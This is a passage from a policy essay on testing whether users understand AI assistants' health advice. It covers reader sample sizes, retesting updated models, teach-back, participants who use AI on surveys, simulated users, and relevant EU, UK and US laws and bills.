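The developer could also contact a random sample of consenting users some days later and ask what the assistant advised and what they did about it. This resembles Willis's confusion audits, with the advantage that the developer can check a log for exactly what the assistant wrote. Scores would probably be lower than in a test where people can consult the text. *Using the teach-back method to improve postpartum maternal-infant health* cites research in which patients accurately recalled less than half of what professionals had told them.

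Diaries can show which advice people keep using. In *More than Decision Support* (2026), a study of patients who used chatbots over time, one woman recorded a rule she had learned from the chatbot, that normal changes in her body might last a day or two, while signs of illness would last more than three days and come with abdominal pain. A doctor who read this entry could check whether the rule was safe for her. A quiz straight after the conversation would not show that she had adopted it.

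Satisfaction surveys are much easier to run than comprehension tests but can't replace them. In *Evaluating interactions of patients with large language models for medical information*, 292 people seeking advice from urologists talked to a chatbot about their own condition and then filled in a survey. Most found the information useful and understandable, but the survey did not test what they had understood.

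Following up with users has its own weaknesses. The people who reply may not be typical, and those who were seriously harmed may be the least likely to reply. The tester often can't tell what the right advice was without the person's medical records. There is also no control group, so a bad outcome may have had nothing to do with the assistant. Still, *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) notes that the scale of health effects from chatbot advice is unknown, and only studies of real users can measure it.

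### How many readings a test would need

Suppose a developer wants to show that more than 90% of readers understand a critical message, and the true figure is 95%. The regulator accepts a 5% risk of passing a message that only 90% understand. The developer wants an 80% chance of passing. The number of readings needed is approximately

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 × √(0.95 × 0.05)) ÷ 0.05]² ≈ 183

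In the normal distribution, 1.645 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance. The 0.05 is the gap between 90% and 95%. The American label studies would need about 250 readers for the same message because they allow only a 2.5% risk of a wrong pass.

| What the test covers | Readings |
|---|---|
| One critical message, one group of readers | 183 |
| 12 topics with one message each, two groups of readers | about 4,400 |
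| The same, with five people reading each answer | about 7,900 |
| The same, with an 80% chance of passing on every message in both groups | about 17,500 |

The third row is higher because people who read the same answer tend to succeed or fail together. If an answer is badly worded, five readers may all misunderstand it, and the last four add little information. Statisticians measure this agreement on a scale where 0 means sharing an answer makes no difference and 1 means all its readers get the same result. At a value of 0.2, with five readers per answer, the developer needs 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many readings. The 0.2 is an assumption, and a pilot study would have to measure the real value.

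Having one reader per answer would avoid the problem, but an expert also has to check each answer. One reader per answer would require 4,400 readings and 4,400 expert checks, while five would require 7,900 readings but only about 1,580 checks. Five readers are cheaper if a check costs more than about 1.25 times as much as a reading, and a doctor's check would certainly cost more than that.

The last row accounts for the need to pass on all 24 combinations of topic and reader group. An assistant that really achieved 95% on every combination would have an 80% chance of passing each one, but if the results were independent, it would pass the whole test only about once in 200 attempts. Raising the chance of an overall pass to 80% takes about 400 readings per combination instead of 183. The regulator could instead allow repeat tests of failed messages, though each repeat gives a bad message another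 chance to pass by luck.

Rare but harmful misreadings require a separate calculation. If 1 reading in 1,000 leads to a dangerous misunderstanding, there is a 5% chance that 3,000 independent readings will include none. A developer who finds none in 3,000 can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000. If the developer finds one case, the same confidence requires about 4,700 readings with no second case. The 7,900 readings in the example might be enough for all 12 topics together, but they include only about 660 per topic. Testing each topic to the same standard would take at least 36,000 readings.

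Paying the readers would not cost much. Bean and colleagues gave each participant £2.25 for up to two scenarios. At £2.25 per reading, 7,900 readings would cost about £17,800, and 17,500 would cost about £39,400. Experts, interviewers and recruitment would cost more. If each person read one answer on each of the 12 topics in an interview, about 660 people could supply the 7,900 readings. Paying them £20 each, as Raynor and Bryant did, would cost about £13,200, but the interviews would take roughly 500 hours at 45 minutes each.

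Whole conversations produce a new text each time, so readers no longer see the same answers, but they still share scenarios. *DischargeBench* ran each of 320 cases five times with every chatbot, but sensibly calculated the uncertainty as if there were 320 results, not 1,600.

### Retesting after an update

Every major AI provider released new models between the data collection and the end of the analysis for *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), a study of how survey participants use AI. A regulator that required a full test of every version might often certify assistants that were no longer available.

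Medicine regulators solve a similar problem by bridging, which lets a company use the test results from one leaflet to support a similar one. Two versions of an assistant may share no wording, so the developer would have to show that they behave alike. It could put the same stored questions to both and compare how accurate the answers are, which critical messages they include, where urgent advice appears, and how often the assistant asks for missing details. The questions would have to stay secret, or the developer could train the new version on them.

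A smaller test with readers could follow. About 44 readings for each message and reader group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in comprehension from 95% to 85%. With five readers per answer, the test would need about 1,900 readings in all, a quarter of the 7,900. On average, about one of the 24 comparisons would raise a false alarm, so the developer would need to retest any message that seemed to get worse.

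A fall of two or three percentage points would usually go unnoticed, and several such falls could add up. The developer should therefore compare each new version with the last one that passed a full test, not the one just before it. Bridging should also cover changes to the company's hidden instructions, because in the trial by Tan and colleagues, different instructions for the same model changed how prepared patients felt for their appointments.

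### Languages and people who read poorly

The European leaflet rules accept a test in one language, which is even harder to justify for an assistant. A leaflet's translator starts from a text that passed, but an assistant answering in Croatian writes a new text, which may contain different facts. Repeating the 7,900 readings in all 24 official EU languages would take about 190,000 readings and some £430,000 in payments at the Oxford rate. The largest AI companies could afford this, but recruiting hundreds of Maltese speakers with poor literacy might not be possible. Full tests in the most widely used languages and small rounds in the others would be a reasonable compromise.

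Online panels are a bad way to find people who read poorly. Chan and colleagues report that everyone in their study correctly answered a question about numbers and risk, and concede that the group may have understood health information better than the public. Interviewers would have to recruit in person, as leaflet testers do.

These participants should also write some of the questions. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* warns that people with little education or health literacy may get systematically worse advice from chatbots. A test would miss this if graduates wrote all the questions and other people only read the answers.

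### Real conversations as test material

The most realistic test questions are in the assistant's own logs, but those logs also contain users' names, illnesses and family quarrels, so researchers are cautious with them. For *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026), they decided to release labels and identifiers for the conversations but not the text.

An independent tester could draw the sample of real questions inside the company's systems and change any details that identify someone. The tester would have to leave spelling mistakes and missing information as they are, since both help make real questions difficult. When an identifying detail also determines the right answer, as a rare disease can, the tester would have to drop the question. Asking users for permission is more respectful, but people may refuse most often when the subject is embarrassing or frightening.

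### Test participants who use AI

People who take paid online tests may get a chatbot to answer for them. Xu and Malkin ran a five-minute survey on two recruitment platforms in summer 2025 and looked for signs of this, such as repeated copying and pasting. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific, which Bean and colleagues also used, and 84% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

Participants who use AI could ruin a comprehension test. Suppose that only half of people understand an answer, but that every participant who uses AI replies correctly. The measured score would be 54% if 8% of participants used AI, and 92% if 84% did. At 92%, a bad answer would look excellent. AI use could also lower the score. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users got a simple multiple-choice question right less often than other people did (67% against 91%), perhaps because they clicked at random.

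Asking participants not to use AI may help. On Prolific, none of the 50 participants who were asked were flagged for AI use, compared with four of the 50 who were not, but a difference that small could be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk seemed to reduce AI use, but 29% of the responses were then useless, such as "traffic jam" in answer to a question about data policies.

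Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and adding open questions such as "What's the shape of a red ball?" Most suspected AI users answered "sphere" or "spherical", while other people usually wrote "round" or "circle". Tricks like this will probably stop working once they become well known. A face-to-face interview is a more dependable safeguard, at least for the most dangerous messages.

### When simulated users are good enough

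Simulated users are too cooperative and predict real people's results poorly, so tests with them should not determine whether an assistant passes. They can still help a developer find faults before it pays human participants. *DischargeBench* presents its own test as a tool for this purpose. Its simulated patients differ in personality, education, health literacy and memory. After each conversation, the researchers remove the diagnosis and treatment from the simulated patient's instructions and ask it six questions, so that the score reflects what the chatbot taught. The best of the eight chatbots scored 0.72 out of 1, and anxious or distrustful simulated patients learned less from all eight.

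If even a cooperative simulated patient misses the advice on when to return to hospital, the developer probably has something to fix. A good score is less informative. One chatbot, GPT-5.4-mini, wrote the hardest text, at about the reading level of an American 15- or 16-year-old, but came second on simulated comprehension. This may be because it covered more of the plan than most, but it could also be because simulated patients have no trouble with hard words. Failures need checking with people too, because Seshadri and colleagues found that, on difficult tasks, simulated users made assistants look worse than they were.

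Simulated users might be acceptable for bridging if their results on earlier versions had matched people's results on the same scenarios, and if the developer did not use them in training. Jang, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health*, rewarded a small chatbot during training whenever a simulated patient did well on a quiz. This is a reasonable way to build a chatbot, but it means a high score with the same simulated patient is no longer independent evidence. Their check with people involved only 13 students. Those taught by the chatbot scored 0.72 on average, compared with 0.65 for those taught by non-experts and 0.75 for those taught by an expert, but with four or five students per group, these differences mean little.

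### Asking users to restate the advice

Nurses and doctors sometimes use a method called teach-back, in which they ask patients to explain in their own words what they have just heard, correct any mistakes, and ask again. An assistant could do the same after giving important advice, for instance by asking, "What would make you call an ambulance tonight?" Unlike a test of sampled answers, this checks whether the user understood the answer they received.

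Teach-back seems to work, although researchers have rarely tested it alone. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) reviewed nine randomised trials with 1,299 participants. The best results were for dosing children's medicine correctly. In one trial, 5.4% of caregivers in the teach-back programme got a daily dose wrong by more than 20%, compared with 47.8% of those given ordinary care. In another, 30.4% made some dosing error at home, compared with 54.2%. But the programmes also included other help, such as picture instructions and demonstrations.

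One trial came closer to isolating the effect of teach-back. All 85 caregivers received visual aids showing how much toothpaste to put on a child's brush, and one group also received teach-back. That group did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The trial was small, and using toothpaste is simpler than taking a new medicine, so this is weak evidence against teach-back.

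Reviews of teach-back with other patients are mostly favourable but have important gaps. *Teach-back*, a broad review, found benefits in 95% of studies, but researchers had usually measured learning immediately after the session. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* reports more consistent improvements in knowledge and self-care than in hospital readmissions. *Patient Education and Counseling Teach Back Techniques in Telehealth* found ten studies of remote teach-back, which is closer to a chat with an AI assistant, and they also reported better knowledge.

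An assistant would reliably use teach-back, which means asking people to explain information in their own words. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* describes a study in which doctors in training believed they used teach-back 60% of the time but did so 2.5% of the time. After training in the method, they used it 53% of the time. But users can close a chat window more easily than they can leave a doctor's appointment, and many would find constant questions annoying, so the assistant should probably ask only about critical messages.

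In interviews, Xuan and colleagues found that extra explanations did not reliably correct a mistaken idea. They then built a chatbot that pointed out when an explanation did not support a user's conclusion, said why, and supplied the missing information. In an online study with 316 people, the chatbot made participants better at recognising unsupported conclusions. The subject was credit decisions, but the result suggests that an assistant should tell users exactly what they have misunderstood rather than just repeat the answer.

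If users restate the advice aloud, the software also has to transcribe their words correctly. *AI-Augmented Teach-Back in Dentistry* cites word error rates of 10% to 15% for speech recognition in structured clinical conversations, and argues that small errors do not matter if they leave the meaning intact. But missing the "not" in "do not take it with alcohol" reverses the meaning.

Restating has a more basic limit because it checks the user's understanding against the assistant's advice, not against the facts. A user who perfectly repeats wrong advice will be told that they have understood it, and may trust it even more. Developers would still have to test accuracy separately. No trial appears to have measured whether asking users to restate an assistant's advice changes what they do. A developer could test this by giving people the same advice, already checked for accuracy, asking a random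 half to restate it, and finding out a week later what both groups had done.

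## Which laws could require such a test, and the case for and against

No law in force in the EU, the UK or the United States appears to require the developer of a general-purpose AI assistant to prove that users understand its answers. But some existing laws come close, and governments are still deciding how to treat chatbots. A testing duty could start small. Leaflet testing began with a short clause about consulting patients, and guidance filled in the rest.

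### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's main rule for chatbots is a disclosure rule. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) has required providers to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content* that the rule applies whether or not a system is general-purpose.

The European Commission adopted guidelines on these duties in July 2026. Another law firm's summary, Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin to Me*, explains that neither a line in the terms and conditions nor a vague label such as "agent" is enough. The notice must appear in the interface at first contact and suit the people likely to see it. Whether the use of AI is obvious depends on the average member of the system's intended audience, so a product for children or older people will usually need to disclose more. A developer that wanted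 to rely on the exception for obvious AI use would be wise to ask some users what they thought they were talking to, but the Act does not require this.

According to a summary by the compliance company TrustArc, notices must also be "understandable", but the Act does not require firms to test them on anyone. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* points out that the guidelines are not binding, so they could not add that duty. However, they are meant to influence how national authorities enforce the Act, so a later version could recommend user testing as a way to show that a notice works. Even a perfect score would prove only that people know they are talking to a machine, which the man who asks an assistant about wine and his sore throat medicine already knows.

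Article 50(4) has more to do with content. Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform people about matters such as public health must label it, unless someone with relevant expertise has properly reviewed it and had the power to reject it. An answer in a private chat is presumably not a publication, and no expert could review every answer before the user reads it.

The Act is stricter about high-risk systems, such as those that judge creditworthiness or sort job applications. Article 13 requires their instructions to be clear and comprehensible to deployers, the organisations that use the systems professionally. The article does not require a test, and someone who uses an assistant at home is not a deployer. A general-purpose assistant usually falls outside the high-risk list, because the list is based largely on the uses that providers intend. These rules do not apply yet. Ropes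 & Gray report that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed most of them to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028.

If the EU added a testing duty, it would already have an enforcer. National authorities enforce most of Article 50, but the EU's AI Office can act when one company provides both the model and the product built on it, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

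### When an assistant is a medical device

Medical device law is a more direct route, because device manufacturers already have to consider how people might misuse their products. In the UK, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* explains that this purpose comes from the product's labelling, instructions and promotional material. The AI Airlock is a programme in which the regulator and companies try out the rules on real products.

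A developer that offers its assistant for every subject and makes no medical claims can therefore argue that it is not selling a device, even if many people ask the assistant about their medicines. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) confirms that the regulator's remit does not cover products that are not devices. Unlike device manufacturers, the makers of these products do not have to monitor safety after release.

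The workshop's delegates, who included clinicians, companies and patient representatives, thought what a product does should matter more than what its maker says about it. They did not want a disclaimer such as "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice" to be decisive. These were the delegates' opinions, not MHRA policy.

They were less convincing on what counts as medical advice. They thought that "You have this disease" was medical advice but "You may have this disease" was not, because it leaves the decision to the user. Yet they also noted in the same document that, for lay users, even an indicative diagnosis may count as a direct one. A frightened person might hardly notice the word "may". If the law depended on such wording, a developer could avoid it by hedging every answer, without making the answers any easier to understand.

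Concrete examples led participants to consider what a product does, not just how its maker describes it. The programme report describes Nu, an AI health coach that the British company Numan treats as a wellness product. Participants were comfortable with Nu giving general tips on diet and exercise, but their view changed when they imagined it explaining a patient's own blood test results. An assistant that keeps a record of someone's symptoms for months may also, in effect, be monitoring a patient, even if its maker never changes the product's description. General-purpose assistants can already explain test results that a user uploads and follow up on a health complaint the user mentioned before.

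Describing a product's purpose narrowly does not keep the product within that purpose, either. TORTUS, another product in the programme, turns recordings of medical consultations into notes. About 39% of its real-world notes showed signs of going beyond the intended purpose without active safeguards, and 20% did with them. If a tool built for one task goes beyond its purpose this often, a developer's statement of its assistant's purpose is weak evidence of what the assistant does.

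Classing an AI assistant as a medical device would bring in usability testing. Under the usual standard, BS EN 62366-1, manufacturers identify the mistakes in use that could cause harm and check whether users make them. The standard sets no pass mark like the leaflet rule's 16 readers out of 20, and MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) warns that it does not fully cover people's tendency to rely too much on AI. In the pilot, monitoring at one of two hospitals found staff relying too much on an AI tool, partly because they were tired and short of time. Someone who consults an assistant at three in the morning may be in a similar state and have no colleague to ask.

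Device status also does not guarantee an outside check. Manufacturers self-certify products in Class I, the lowest-risk class, and nobody verifies the statement of intended purpose when such a product enters the market. A testing duty would mean little for an assistant in this class unless the regulator also looked at the results.

British law may soon change. In September 2026, a National Commission made 44 recommendations on AI in healthcare, and the government accepted all of them on 6 October, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). The recommendations include updating the definition of a medical device to clarify when software counts as one, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The effect on assistants will depend on whether the new definition is based on how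 people use a product or still relies mainly on the maker's claims.

### American bills that rely on lawsuits

The *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would combine disclosure, published risk assessments and liability. It would require a notice that the user is talking to a chatbot, both before the first answer and every hour after that. The notice's type could be no smaller than the largest text on the screen. These requirements cover how the notice is presented, so a company could comply without checking whether anyone understood it.

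Companies would also have to assess their chatbots every month for the risk of certain harms, emotional dependence and compulsive use, and publish information about the results every quarter. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would choose the measures. It could perhaps include a comprehension test where misunderstanding could lead to a harm the bill covers, but the bill does not require this.

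The liability clause is more radical. It would let someone injured through using a chatbot recover damages even if the company had taken all reasonable care. For example, a company could be liable if its assistant gave a correct but confusing answer about a dose and the user took too much. This would give companies a reason to test their assistants' answers on people first. The user would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the injury, though the bill would help a little by entitling users to any chat logs the company had kept. But many people would never connect an injury with something they had read weeks earlier.

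In *People-First Chatbot Bill*, the privacy group EPIC compares chatbots to faulty airbags and chargers that catch fire. It argues that companies should be held responsible for harm to users of any age, and stresses that the bill, which it developed with two other organisations, would not outlaw chatbots. The comparison works better for false answers than for misunderstood ones, because an airbag either opens or doesn't, while the effect of an answer depends partly on the reader.

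New York's Senate Bill S7263 is blunter. According to TechRadar's *New York lawmakers move to block AI chatbots*, it would make companies liable if their chatbots gave advice that only a licensed professional may give, such as how to treat a particular patient's illness. Users could sue, and a disclaimer would not protect the company. Chatbots could still give general educational explanations.

This could make answers harder to act on. A chatbot could presumably explain that alcohol adds to the drowsiness some medicines cause, but "Don't drink tonight, because you took a tablet at six" looks more like advice. A cautious developer would have the chatbot give the general explanation and leave users to apply it to themselves, which people often get wrong. A comprehension rule would instead push developers to have it say plainly what the user should do.

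Neither bill appears to have become law. The text of the People-First Chatbot Act dates from July 2026, and the bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. The New York bill had unanimous support in a Senate committee by spring 2026, and will also lapse if the legislature does not pass it by the end of the year. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) found that many states had introduced bills on liability for harm from AI tools, but that none had passed one in 2026 by the time of the review.

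### The case for a duty

Bean and colleagues, who ran the Oxford trial, recommend systematic testing with human users before developers release chatbots for healthcare. Their results support this, because neither the chatbots' medical exam scores nor tests with simulated patients predicted how well people would do when using them.

Organisations that write health information want AI companies to meet standards like those for regulated sources. Sophie Randall directs the Patient Information Forum, a British membership body for people who work in health information. In *AI models providing health information must operate within a regulatory framework*, Randall (2026) says the forum told the MHRA that models giving health advice should be regulated as medical devices. She argues that voluntary action has been too slow. In May 2025, the forum and about 70 health charities sent Google a dossier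 of inaccurate AI summaries. By her account, Google removed potentially dangerous content only after the *Guardian* published an investigation in January 2026.

Randall also describes a test in which staff at The Eve Appeal, a cancer charity, posed as patients with warning signs of gynaecological cancers in 25 scenarios. ChatGPT failed to identify ovarian and vulval cancer as possible causes. This is worrying, but it was a small test of accuracy and is weak evidence about comprehension. The charities also have something to gain from stricter rules, because six in ten say they have lost web traffic since Google introduced its summaries.

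Equal treatment alone does not justify a duty to test assistants. A medicine company has to test its leaflet, but a newspaper column about the same medicine needs no test, and the forum's own quality mark for health information is voluntary. Supporters of a duty therefore have to show that an assistant is more like the leaflet than the newspaper. Their best argument is that an assistant answers one person's question about their own situation, often just before they act. Newspaper readers know the column was not written about them, and an editor has usually checked it.

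Scale is another reason. Delegates at the MHRA workshop pointed out that an error rate that looks low before release can still affect many patients. Individual users can't detect such a pattern of errors because they see only their own conversations.

### The case against, and some replies

The cost of testing is a weak objection for the largest developers. Payments to readers in the 12-topic example come to about £17,800, although experts and interviewers would cost more. Delay is a more serious objection. Developers replace their models often, and if a new version gives better advice than the old one, the public has to keep using the old one while a regulator waits for results.

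Device regulators are developing a solution to this problem, the "predetermined change control plan", which sets out in advance which updates a company may make, what evidence each needs and when the company must undo one. The MHRA programme report describes such a plan for an NHS tool that summarises patients' records at discharge. An update does not go ahead if the new version fails to meet the plan's limits, such as the limit on how often it invents facts. A developer could add comprehension scores to these limits. Draft British regulations would allow these plans, but only for devices that an outside body assesses, so an assistant that is not a device would need separate legislation.

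A testing requirement could deprive people of useful advice, which worries those who see assistants as a cheap source of expertise. An opinion article in Newsday criticises American policy for concentrating on AI for doctors and hospitals and neglecting what general-purpose tools could do for patients. If every medical answer needed a test, developers might make their assistants refuse medical questions. Some delegates at the MHRA workshop would have welcomed that, as they recommended that unregulated models stop giving medical advice so that patients would rely on regulated sources. They gave no evidence that patients would do so, and many patients might instead ask a friend or no one.

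A well-designed duty could reduce this risk by counting an unnecessary refusal as a failure. Regulators should also compare an assistant with what people would otherwise use, because demanding perfection could remove an assistant that is better than the alternatives. The Oxford trial found no such benefit from 2024 models, but newer ones may do better. A testing duty would produce evidence on whether they do.

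In the United States, a duty would also have to be compatible with the constitutional protection of free speech. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court sided with pregnancy centres that objected to notices California required them to display, and declined to treat professionals' speech as a separate, less protected category. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In a 2025 case against Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that it was.

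In the United States, a ban on certain answers would be the easiest rule to challenge on free speech grounds. A rule that stopped an assistant discussing a subject until it had passed a test might be just as easy to challenge. A duty to run a test and publish the score would be easier to defend, because American courts give governments more room to make businesses disclose plain facts about their services. A developer could still object that a score on the regulator's chosen test is not a plain fact. Such challenges are less of a problem in Europe, where human rights law allows proportionate limits on expression to protect health.

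A duty to test could also entrench the largest companies, because the number of readers a test needs hardly depends on how many users a product has. Payments of £17,800 come to £1.78 per user for a product with 10,000 users, but less than a fiftieth of a penny for one with 100 million. The simplest remedy is to exempt small products, as Ayres and Schwartz proposed for contract terms. This would leave some people unprotected, but a rare misunderstanding harms fewer people when a product has fewer users. Regulators could help mid-sized developers by paying for the questions and expert checks that all of them need.

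Opponents are right that the safety benefit is unproven. No study has shown that leaflet testing prevented injuries, and the trial with nurses supports only the narrower claim that tested instructions can reduce some mistakes. A legislature that still wanted a testing duty could introduce it one subject at a time, in random order, and compare what happened to users. It could also make the duty expire after a few years unless the results justified keeping it.

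People might also trust a tested assistant too much. The workshop's delegates worried that companies were using Class I registration as a mark of quality, when it only shows that a device is registered. If an assistant passed a test on medicines and displayed a badge, users might trust it just as much on tax. Publishing a separate result for each subject would be safer than awarding a badge.

### Narrower duties

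A legislature could require testing in only some cases. The table shows one plausible way to set up each version of the requirement.

| Duty | Who tests | Who checks | What failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only products marketed for health or money | The developer or a firm it hires | The medical device or financial regulator | The developer cannot market the product for that purpose |
| Only critical messages, in all large assistants | An independent tester, using secret questions | The regulator, which also chooses the messages | The developer must fix the answers by a deadline and show a tested notice until then |
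| Only publishing the results | The developer, using a standard method | The regulator, by repeating some of the tests | A low score brings no penalty, but a false or missing report brings a fine |
| Enforcement after release | An independent auditor, using a sample of real users | The regulator | An order to fix the problem, then fines or compensation |

A duty limited to products marketed for health or finance would fit existing law best. The UK's Consumer Duty already requires regulated financial firms to consider customers' understanding, and a health product's marketing may make it a medical device. But this version would burden specialised products such as ChatGPT Health and exempt ordinary chatbots, even when people ask both the same question. The workshop's delegates saw a similar problem with safeguards, which could drive users from regulated tools to general-purpose ones. A regulator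 could close much of the gap by including any assistant that receives many health questions, a number developers could estimate from their logs.

Testing only critical messages would address this, because the duty would depend on the subject and not on the marketing. It would also focus spending on answers about subjects such as overdoses and chest pain. If people misunderstood what to do after an overdose, the assistant could show a fixed panel with the emergency number while the developer worked on the answers. The main risk is that developers would pass by telling everyone to call an ambulance, so the test should include minor complaints and count unnecessary advice to seek emergency care as a failure.

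A law that only required developers to publish their results would be the easiest to introduce and probably the safest under American free speech law. The People-First Chatbot Act's quarterly reports could be adapted to include them. Few users would read the scores, for the reasons Willis gives for doubting disclosure in general, but journalists, charities and hospitals choosing a product might. According to *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the National Commission recommended a similar measure for medical devices, which would let the public search for safety information on particular AI devices. A standard method is essential, because otherwise each developer would choose the test that gave it the best score.

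Enforcement after release would avoid delay and measure what happens to real users, which tests before release can miss. For example, a safeguard meant to stop people manipulating TORTUS worked well in virtual tests but made no significant difference in practice, because real users were not trying to manipulate the system. But with enforcement after release, people may be hurt before anyone notices a problem. The MHRA pilot found that end users and manufacturers did not use the existing reporting systems enough, so regulators cannot rely on complaints and an auditor would have to look for problems.

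The National Commission's idea of staged authorisation, which it compares to a learner driver's L-plates, is a compromise between testing before and after release. A new AI model would first operate under close supervision and be approved for wider use once it had performed safely. This would be hard to impose on an assistant that millions of people already use, but a developer could release each major update to a small share of users and let an auditor question some of them about the advice they received. If too many had misunderstood it, everyone else would stay on the old version until the developer fixed the problem.
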